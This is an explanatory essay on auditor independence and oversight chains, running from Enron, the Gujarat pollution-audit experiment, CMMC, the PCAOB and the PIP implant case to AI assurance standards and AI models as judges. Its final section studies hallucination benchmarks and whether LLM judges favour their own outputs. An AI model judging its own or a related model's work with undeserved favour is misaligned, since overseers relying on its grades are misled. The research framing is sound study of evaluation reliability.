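The consulting fees attracted much of the criticism, and in 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. But even without consulting, Andersen would have had $25 million a year to lose. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to force companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed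 third-party auditors' incentives.

A common safeguard limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives 10% or 15% of annual fees as typical benchmarks. Andersen would have passed easily, because Enron provided less than 1% of its worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. But the partners who handled Enron depended on it far more than the firm did.

This also explains why Andersen's reputation didn't protect investors. The firm had far more than $52 million to lose, and in 2002 it collapsed. But the people closest to the account stood to get much of the benefit of keeping Enron happy, while the whole firm bore the loss. One remedy is to make individuals answerable, and *Frontier AI Auditing* cites evidence from finance that audits improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

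### Shopping for a favourable rating

Enron kept one auditor for its whole existence. A company can also try several assessors and publish the best result, much as Wardnote's supplier could discard its bad tests. The company can get a favorable result this way even if every assessor is honest.

Suppose half of all note-taking systems deserve to pass a safety test. Laboratories pass every good system but also, by mistake, 10% of the bad ones. If each supplier goes to one laboratory, 50 good systems and 5 bad ones pass out of every 100, so 91% of the passes are correct. Now let suppliers try up to five laboratories and publish only the best result. A bad system's chance of at least one pass is:

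1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

About 20 bad systems now pass along with the 50 good ones, so only 71% of passes are correct. The calculation assumes laboratories make mistakes independently, and shopping would help less if they all missed the same faults. Shopping helps more when the judgement is difficult. If laboratories wrongly passed 30% of bad systems, five attempts would give a bad system an 83% chance of passing at least once.

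But the laboratories may not stay honest. Duflo and colleagues describe how an auditor in such a market gains from a reputation for leniency, which helps it keep its current clients and attract new ones. A client may also pay only if it likes the report. And if both sides agree on the contents in advance, the auditor can save money by not measuring anything, then take business from careful auditors by charging less.

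Making clients pay up front removes only part of this incentive. Credit rating agencies accepted such a rule in a 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general. An agency then gets its fee even if the rating is low, but the client can still hire another agency next year. Requiring suppliers to disclose every laboratory they hired would also help, because a clinic that saw one pass and four failures would know to doubt the pass.

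Some evidence suggests that having business at stake affects ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. A difference in method alone can't easily explain that pattern, but companies weren't randomly assigned to agencies. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomised the arrangement itself.

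### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors apparently weren't taking all the measurements.

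Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits, left 240 under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a treatment with four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
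- **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **An accuracy bonus, in the second year only.** The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at some plants under the old rules. The researchers could then compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups:

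| Result near the end of the second year | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks didn't find the same concentration of plants in that range, as they would have if plants were aiming for it to avoid paying for more pollution control than they needed. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, while 59% of the back-checks were above it. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

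The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the remaining gap between 39% and 14% shows that some readings were still invented.

The effect can't be due only to better auditors volunteering for the new system. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules. A stricter version of this comparison, which also uses the back-checks, points in the same direction but is too imprecise to be conclusive by itself. Overall, the evidence suggests that auditors knew how to measure pollution properly and did so more often when they had an incentive to.

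About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a unit based on how much readings vary between plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

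The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits thus changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

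A parallel experiment suggests that more scrutiny doesn't automatically have this effect. The regulator increased its own inspections from about two a year to about four at randomly selected plants. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports, from a preliminary analysis, that these plants received more citations for violations but did not pollute significantly less.

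### Which change did the work?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Testing each combination would split the sample into 16 groups of about 30 plants, too few per group to detect anything but a very large effect.

There is tentative evidence about two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. The pollution that auditors reported at treated plants declined during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. No such jump occurred under the old rules. The timing suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise it, and something else could have changed that January. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately after the engineers had back-checked one of their plants.

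Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept the higher fee and still invent the readings. With back-checks alone, a lenient auditor would still be attractive to the next client. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. This argument is plausible, but it isn't experimental evidence. A government that copied only the central payment couldn't cite the 80% reduction as evidence that its reform would work.

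The result may also be hard to transfer to AI. A back-check in Gujarat repeated a standard measurement with the same equipment at the same outlet. Counting phantom medicines in Wardnote's notes is similar enough, but two honest experts could disagree about whether a company has adequate safeguards against misuse. Paying auditors a bonus for matching the second expert might teach them to give conventional answers. Random assignment also has a drawback, since an auditor needs time to understand a complex company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to such companies for longer than a year.

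The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the engineers who did the back-checks began to collude with the auditors.

### Who else could pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists several alternatives to the auditee-pays model for AI. It considers insurers and regulators especially promising but doesn't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence beyond Gujarat. Some of its contributors work for organisations that audit or insure AI companies, so they have an interest in the answer. Each alternative removes the direct payment and creates a different problem:

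| Who pays | Why it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They care only about losses they cover |
| An industry levy | No single company can withhold the fee | Large companies may control the body that spends it |
| A regulator's pool | The regulator can assign auditors and order back-checks | It depends on the regulator's budget, skill and independence |
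| Customers | They suffer if a product fails | Each would prefer that another customer paid |

Having an insurer pay the auditor works well for ordinary accidents. If an insurer covers Wardnote's supplier for up to $10 million, it has good reason to find out how often a phantom medicine could lead to a lawsuit. But if a security failure could cause $500 million of harm, the insurer would pay at most 2% of it, and would have correspondingly little reason to fund a more expensive audit. It may also exclude such a risk altogether.

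A small levy can raise a lot of money. If AI developers with combined annual revenue of $20 billion paid 0.1% of it, the fund would have $20 million a year. However, the companies could still share an interest in lenient auditors, and if an industry body did the hiring, they would collectively be hiring their own auditors. A government could instead collect the levy and let an independent board control the spending.

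A regulator's pool is closest to the Gujarat arrangement, although in Gujarat the researchers raised the money for the study. The pool works only if the regulator wants accurate audits. A regulator that has already approved a product may not welcome a report that the approval was a mistake. One with a small budget may hire the cheapest auditors, which would bring back the problem of auditors reporting readings they never took.

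Customers benefit from accurate grades but struggle to organise an audit together. Suppose an audit of Wardnote costs $200,000 and is worth $2,000 to each of 400 clinics, or $800,000 in total. No single clinic would pay for it, and each would rather wait for a copy of someone else's report. Customers can also want a lenient grade. A clinic that needs a certificate to satisfy its own inspectors may care more about having one than about whether it is accurate.

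All four models fail if the supplier still selects the auditor. If an insurer pays for the audit but lets Wardnote's supplier choose from ten laboratories, the supplier can respond to a strict report by switching to one of the other nine. An arrangement in which the supplier neither pays nor chooses the auditor, as in the Gujarat experiment, is harder to get around.

### Three hard cases

An internal audit team can be independent of the engineers. Suppose Wardnote's supplier has a team that didn't work on the product, chooses its own tests, can open any file, and reports directly to the board. If its management and resources are separate enough, IEC 61508 might let it serve as an independent organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* considers such a team too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. Both positions are reasonable for their purposes. The team is well placed to catch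 mistakes for a board that wants to know about them. But the company employs the team, can cut its budget and decides whether to publish its findings, so a clinic has little protection if the board doesn't want to know about mistakes.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer that pays it nothing. For example, a donor-funded non-profit that tests AI models before release might need the developer's permission to see the next model, and rely on early access to keep its staff, donors and reputation. Losing that access could hurt it more than losing a fee would hurt a commercial auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators in this position may feel pressure to avoid or soften critical findings, even if the developer never asks them to. An evaluator's statement that it "received no payment" is therefore an incomplete disclosure. A contract that guarantees access to the next few models,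 whatever the findings, would remove much of the pressure, and a legal right of access would remove more.

The last case is an expert who owns shares in the developer. Many people with the right skills used to work for AI companies and received part of their pay in shares. If an expert holds $500,000 of these shares and a damning report would lower their value by 10%, publishing it would cost the expert $50,000. Someone with $100,000 in an index fund that has 2% of its money in the same company would lose only $200. It would be reasonable to exclude the first person from leading the audit and to ignore the second person's holding.

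*Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but would let other experts who hold shares contribute if they disclose them. This compromise keeps scarce expertise available and accommodates former employees of private companies, who often can't sell their shares quickly. However, an independent lead auditor could sign what a shareholding subcontractor had written. Readers would need to know which parts of the work the shareholder did, and whether someone without shares had repeated them.

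## Accreditation and the supervision of auditors

A laboratory can be independent of Wardnote's supplier and still be bad at counting phantom medicines. A clinic can't easily tell this from the laboratory's report, so it relies on one body to have examined the laboratory and on another to have examined that examiner.

### From the standard to the peer evaluators

Suppose a standards body publishes a requirement that note-taking systems put a phantom medicine in at most 0.1% of notes. The supplier builds Wardnote to meet it, and a laboratory tests whether it does. An accreditation body then examines the laboratory by reading its procedures, checking the staff's qualifications and watching them carry out a test. Accreditation bodies have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and their counterparts from other countries visit to check whether they follow it.

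| Link | What it checks | Its sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Nothing; it writes the requirements | None |
| Supplier | Its own product | Keeping the product off the market |
| Assessor | The supplier's product or management | Refusing or withdrawing a certificate |
| Accreditation body | The assessor's competence and impartiality | Suspending, narrowing or withdrawing accreditation |
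| Peer evaluators | Whether the accreditation body follows ISO/IEC 17011 | Ending recognition of its accreditations abroad |

Each step up the chain is further from the product. The laboratory listens to recordings, the accreditation body mostly looks at how the laboratory works, and the peer evaluators look at how the accreditation body works. If the laboratory misses a fault in the notes, the bodies above it are unlikely to find it.

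The sanctions also get harder to use. A laboratory can fail one product and carry on, but an accreditation body has reason to hesitate before withdrawing a laboratory's accreditation, because doing so may ruin the business and cast doubt on hundreds of certificates that customers already rely on.

An assessor may be able to choose whichever accreditor suits it best. European Union law prevents this by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which may not compete with those of other countries. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete for the same laboratories.

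### Common Criteria: an official behind each certificate

Common Criteria, the scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, adds a national certification body, typically a government agency, to this chain. The developer hires a laboratory, which must be accredited and must also hold a licence or similar approval from the certification body. The laboratory does the evaluation, but the certification body follows the work, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate. A laboratory that is too lenient has to get each such result past an official, and it risks losing its licence if the official catches the leniency.

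About 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, and those that issue them examine each other's certification bodies. Until 2014, members had to accept foreign certificates up to the fourth of the seven levels. Since then, they have had to accept them only up to the second, unless the evaluation used requirements that the members had drawn up together. At higher levels more depends on the evaluator's judgement, so a country has less reason to assume that a foreign laboratory would reach the same result as its own.

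### CMMC: self-assessment, private assessors, government assessors

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has about 200,000 suppliers and can't put an official behind every certificate. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) reserves government assessors for the most sensitive work. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes three levels:

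| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract details not meant for release | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled but unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, for more sensitive work, an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical unclassified information | 110 plus 24 more | A government assessment centre, every three years |

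Contractors at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), officials may not award or extend a contract to a company that lacks a current passing assessment at the level the contract requires.

The department had evidence that self-assessment wasn't working. Contractors score themselves against the 110 requirements on a scale from −203 to 110, and many reported scores near the top. When the government centre assessed about 300 companies, only about 25% met all 110 requirements, according to John Ellis, an official quoted in Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. The other 75% did not necessarily misreport their scores, since a company that accurately reports meeting 108 requirements also falls short of full compliance. The 300 may also differ from other suppliers, for example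 if the centre chose companies with unusually sensitive work. Still, Ellis said the companies' own scores showed the opposite of the official results.

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and later paid $4.6 million to settle allegations of fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The whistleblower who had brought the lawsuit received $851,000 of the settlement. Such rewards make detection more likely without adding inspectors, but they work only if someone inside the company knows that the score is wrong.

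The private assessors were supposed to fix this problem, but the department also had trouble checking them. A non-profit called The Cyber AB authorises and accredits them under a contract for which the government pays nothing. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) reviewed 11 assessment firms that The Cyber AB had authorised. For two firms, The Cyber AB had not kept a signed agreement and code of conduct, and for four it had not verified that the person in charge of quality control had the required certificate. For all 11, it had not adequately verified that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality controller. The Inspector General's office also substantiated two of three hotline allegations about the process.

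None of this shows that the 11 firms did bad assessments. But the government centre's own check of a candidate firm wouldn't have shown whether the assessments were good, because it tests whether the firm protects its own computers. A firm can do that well and still be poor at finding security flaws in other companies' systems. The main evidence of that skill came from the staff checks, which were the weak part of the process.

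The inspectors criticized the department for having no process of its own to verify the accreditor's work. The department planned to rely solely on the accreditor's conformity with ISO/IEC 17011. When the audit came out, five of its ten recommendations remained unresolved because officials had not agreed to them or had not proposed enough action.

Assessors were also in short supply. In December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms, and GAO warned that the department had not worked out what to do if private capacity fell short. By August 2026, after roughly a year and a half, about 2,000 contractors had obtained Level 2 certificates. If a tenth of the 200,000 suppliers needed one, certifying them all at that pace would take 15 years. Because each certificate lasts three years, the scheme would need to work five times as fast to keep up with renewals.

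On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made private assessments a general requirement from November. The official reasons were prohibitive costs and a lack of assessors (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*). Contracts can now require only self-assessments, and the government assesses selected companies (Department of War, *About CMMC*). SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause, but many came from companies that would have had to pay for the assessments. In October, a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

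The Cyber AB (2026) argued against a return to self-assessment, which it called a failed method. Its general argument deserves less weight because the accreditor would lose its purpose if private assessments ended. Its account of its own experience is more persuasive because it is embarrassing. It admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed, and explained that IT staff who report a fault to their managers may appear to be confessing to bad work.

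Contractors have also become less confident in their own scores. In a survey for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, the share who were extremely or very confident fell from 89% to 65%, even though the scores were at a record high (Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*). Only 67% of respondents had submitted a score, according to MeriTalk.

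### The PCAOB: reopening finished audits

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron collapsed. Its inspectors choose from a firm's finished audits and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign. They inspect firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies, and it must publish a report on every inspection.

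A deficiency in the most serious category means that the auditor signed without enough evidence. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte that this doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

The PCAOB reported a deficiency rate of 46% across all inspected firms in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For audits of brokerage firms, the rate was over 75% in 2024 and 66% in 2025 (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)). Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these figures probably overstate the rate among all audits.

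The four largest firms do much better. Their combined deficiency rate was 26% in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 5% for Deloitte and for Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. The next two firms, Grant Thornton and BDO, had 33% and 34%. The differences among the largest four could easily be due to chance, since with 64 inspected audits per firm, Deloitte had three deficient ones and KPMG about eight.

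However, chance can't plausibly explain the fall from 20% to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of it happening by chance at 1 in 14,000 and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. Ernst & Young's rate went from 37% to 28% to 5% in three years. The post raises the question of whether the inspectors became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut the PCAOB's budget. Firms can contest findings before publication, first with the board and then with the SEC, and the public never sees the findings they get removed.

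The post calls this explanation speculative. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents audit firms, treats the same figures as evidence of meaningful progress. The rate alone can't show which interpretation is right, since it would fall if audits improved, if inspectors became more lenient, or if they chose easier audits. It would help to compare the published findings with the drafts, which firms may show to their clients' audit committees. If many of the approved accounts later need correcting, that would also count against the view that audits have improved.

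The board also cannot publish its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This gives firms a strong reason to act, but a company choosing an auditor may never learn that the problems existed.

### PIP: a certified factory and the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It had approval to use a medical silicone gel but filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel not approved for that use. In Europe, an outside assessor called a notified body must approve such devices. A national authority designates and supervises each notified body, but the manufacturer chooses and pays it. PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier.

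TÜV Rheinland had to review the implants' design documents and audit PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the unapproved gel. It did not test the implants or look through PIP's business records during those years. French officials uncovered the fraud at the factory in 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. A French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

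Every level of oversight was in place, and the certifier was well known and qualified, but its check depended on what PIP chose to show it. A German patient argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong gel. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply. PIP had collapsed by then, so many victims sued the certifier. French courts disagreed for years about its liability, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent.

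Under the reforms, experts from the European Commission and other countries joined national authorities in assessing notified bodies from 2013, which made it harder for a country to be lenient with its own notified bodies. A 2017 regulation, which took effect for most purposes in 2021, required notified bodies to visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. A surprise visit with a chemical test of the gel would have caught PIP.

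Stricter supervision had a drawback, as it did in the American defence scheme. Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new rules, manufacturers waited longer for certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines so that hospitals would not lose existing devices.

### Who audits the accreditor?

If a supplier needs an assessor to be trusted, and the assessor needs an accreditor, then the accreditor seems to need an auditor too, and so on without end. The CMMC audit gives this objection some force, because a department had relied on its accreditor without checking whether the accreditor did its job.

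More layers of supervision help only if they examine different evidence. Suppose a laboratory, an accreditor and a peer evaluator would each miss 30% of unsafe products. If their mistakes are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of unsafe products get past all three. If all three rely on the same misleading file, as many as 30% get past. PIP's fraud continued for years under a system with several layers, none of which tested the gel.

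One reply is that the chain can end with a public authority, which has legal powers and answers to voters. There are also fewer bodies to check at each higher level. The Pentagon can't inspect 200,000 suppliers, but it can examine one accreditor thoroughly. Public authority doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. A government can weaken its own inspectors or suspend a scheme because it is expensive, so trust in the chain would still depend on politics.

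Liability gives assessors a reason to be careful even without an accreditor, because they lose money if they have to compensate victims of their carelessness. However, courts took more than a decade to settle what TÜV Rheinland owed, and an assessor can go bankrupt or exclude liability in its contract. Liability also does little about harms that nobody can trace to a particular certificate.

Sampled back-checks answer the objection more directly because they retest systems without relying on the laboratories or their accreditor. Suppose 100 laboratories have each passed 200 note-taking systems, and an independent team retests a random 200 of the 20,000. If 10 should have failed, the error rate is about 5%, and very probably between 2% and 9%. That figure includes the effects of mistakes by both the laboratories and an accreditor that approved bad ones. Somebody still has to trust the team,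 but it can test itself by planting errors in some of the recordings. Whoever planted them knows the right answers, so no other expert has to judge whether the team found them.

Publishing the error rates lets outsiders use them and notice sudden changes. The public can question the fall to 8% only because the PCAOB publishes its results. But a published rate is only as reliable as the inspections behind it. Of the four replies, back-checks are the strongest where a test has a clear answer. The other three mainly help ensure that someone pays for the checks and acts on the results.

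### What exists for AI

AI has several parts of such a chain, but they cover different things:

| Scheme | What it assesses | Management process or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI systems | Management process |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001 | Neither; it concerns the certifier |
| AEF-1 | The terms on which outsiders evaluate a model | Neither; it concerns the evaluation |
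| SOC 2 | A service company's controls, such as who may open customer files | Management process |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the safeguards around it | Both |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks, monitor its systems and correct problems. An accredited certifier can audit this and issue a certificate. Wardnote's supplier could honestly earn one even if the product put a phantom medicine in 0.5% of notes, as long as the supplier had measured the problem and had a plan for it. The certificate is still useful, since a company without such a process might not know its error rate. But a clinic that took it as proof of accurate notes would make the same mistake PIP's customers made about a certified quality system.

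ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds to the general rules for certifiers. It sets out what their auditors need to know about AI and how they should plan an audit, and accreditation bodies can require certifiers to follow it. Together with ISO/IEC 17011, which sets requirements for accreditation bodies, it gives ISO/IEC 42001 a complete chain of oversight from supplier to peer evaluator, though no one in that chain is required to test what a model does.

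AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation, including the evaluator's independence, its access to the model and its freedom to report. A model can do badly in an evaluation that meets AEF-1, so a supplier can't cite the standard as evidence that its product is safe.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, covers behaviour most extensively. The company and the American accountants' institute now offer it together with SOC 2. Accountants examine the controls, and technical testers test the agent every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination promising but argues that assessors must also demonstrate their competence and independence, which the White House's recent accord with AI companies does not define. Desai's firm sells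 accredited AI assurance and would benefit from this requirement.

Quarterly retesting suits AI better than a three-year certificate, but an update between tests can still make the last result out of date. Each round needs repeated trials because the same input can produce different outputs, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. Accreditors also need agreed test methods to judge whether a laboratory is competent. Nine countries and the European Union are working to develop these methods, and the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is part of that effort.

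No organization yet oversees AI assessors the way the PCAOB oversees accountants. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, and separate funding for studies of audit quality. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that overseers regularly retest assessors' competence, keep public registers and publish disciplinary outcomes. It also recommends requiring assessors to carry liability insurance once the market can supply it.

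The government would approve the standards of the proposed auditor of auditors, which would give the body authority but also expose it to the kind of political pressure the PCAOB has faced. A rule fixed in advance on how many audits to repeat, and how to choose them, would make it harder to weaken the body without anyone noticing. For tests of behaviour, the body could also publish the repeated results next to the originals, with confidential details removed, so that outsiders could calculate the error rate themselves.

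## AI models as judges of themselves and of related models

Repeating enough audits to learn their error rate takes a lot of labour, and AI models can do much of it. Wardnote's supplier could have a model compare every note with its recording, which would be far too expensive for people to do. The value of the resulting grade depends on what the model judges and who checks its work.

| Arrangement | Example | What a clinic would want to know |
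|---|---|---|
| A model states its confidence | Wardnote marks a dose as "uncertain" | Are the marked doses wrong more often than the others? |
| A model reviews its own output | Wardnote rereads its note against the recording | Does it find mistakes it made the first time? |
| A model judges a related model | A newer model from the same developer grades the notes | Would it grade a rival's notes as kindly? |
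| A model does an assessor's work under human direction | A laboratory's model searches 10,000 notes for problems | How much of the search do the staff check? |

### What a model's confidence is worth

A model that indicates which questions it can't answer gives readers a simple evidence tier for each response. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests how well models do this. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, and a model may decline to answer any of them. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly.

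Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

It is easy to misread 59% as the share of all answers that are wrong. Two invented models, each facing 1,000 questions, show the difference:

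| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 22 |
| Questions declined | 164 | 528 |
| Hallucination rate | 236/400 = 59% | 22/550 = 4% |
| Share of its answers that are correct | 600/836 = 72% | 450/472 = 95% |

Model A knows more, but a reader who can't check the answers is better off with Model B. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In one of its rankings, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

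Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores even though the models hadn't changed. The firm also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on public and private questions differed by at most 0.2 points, so models don't seem to have gained much from seeing the public questions in advance.

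The benchmark tests recall of facts, while a claim like "checked against the recording" is about the model's own work. A model could be good at declining obscure history questions and still mark "fifty" as certain when the doctor said "fifteen". A clinic would have to test Wardnote's confidence marks directly. If doses marked "certain" were wrong once in 1,000 times and doses marked "uncertain" once in 20, staff would know which doses to check first, though some marked "certain" would still be wrong.

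### Does a model favour its own work?

Research on self-preference usually starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024). Using news summaries, the study found that models' ability to recognise their own writing correlated with a tendency to prefer it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a 2023 study had already reported that AI judges favour their own answers.

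The obvious objection is that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. If Wardnote's model writes the better note in 70% of comparisons with a rival, an unbiased judge should choose Wardnote's note 70% of the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate deserved votes from undeserved ones. Let *a* be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, *v* the chance that it votes for its own answer in those cases, and *u* the chance that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Then:

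bias = (1 − *a*) × *u* − *a* × (1 − *v*)

With *a* = 0.7, *v* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.4, the bias is 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05. The judge picks itself 75% of the time, only 5 percentage points too often, because two larger errors partly cancel out. It wrongly picks itself in 12% of all comparisons and wrongly votes against itself in 7%.

Earlier studies had treated *u*, the rate at which a judge votes for its own inferior answer, as the harmful part of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues saw that even *u* can be misleading, because a judge tends to write worse answers to questions it finds hard, and it may be bad at judging any answer to those questions. So they replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and measured how often the judge voted for it. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference.

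They applied this control to the methods of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a significant effect. The results varied a lot between judges:

| Judge and task | Chance of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers | Questions |
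|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65% | 23 points | 58 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54% | 20 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice knowledge | 36% | 0.3 points | 145 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points | 59 |

The last row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' summary task, in which GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models' inferior summaries. This seriously challenges the original finding but isn't decisive, because another model, GPT-5, decided which summaries were inferior. In the first two rows, some larger models still favour themselves, but the samples are small because strong models make few mistakes. All of these judges are old by late-2026 standards.

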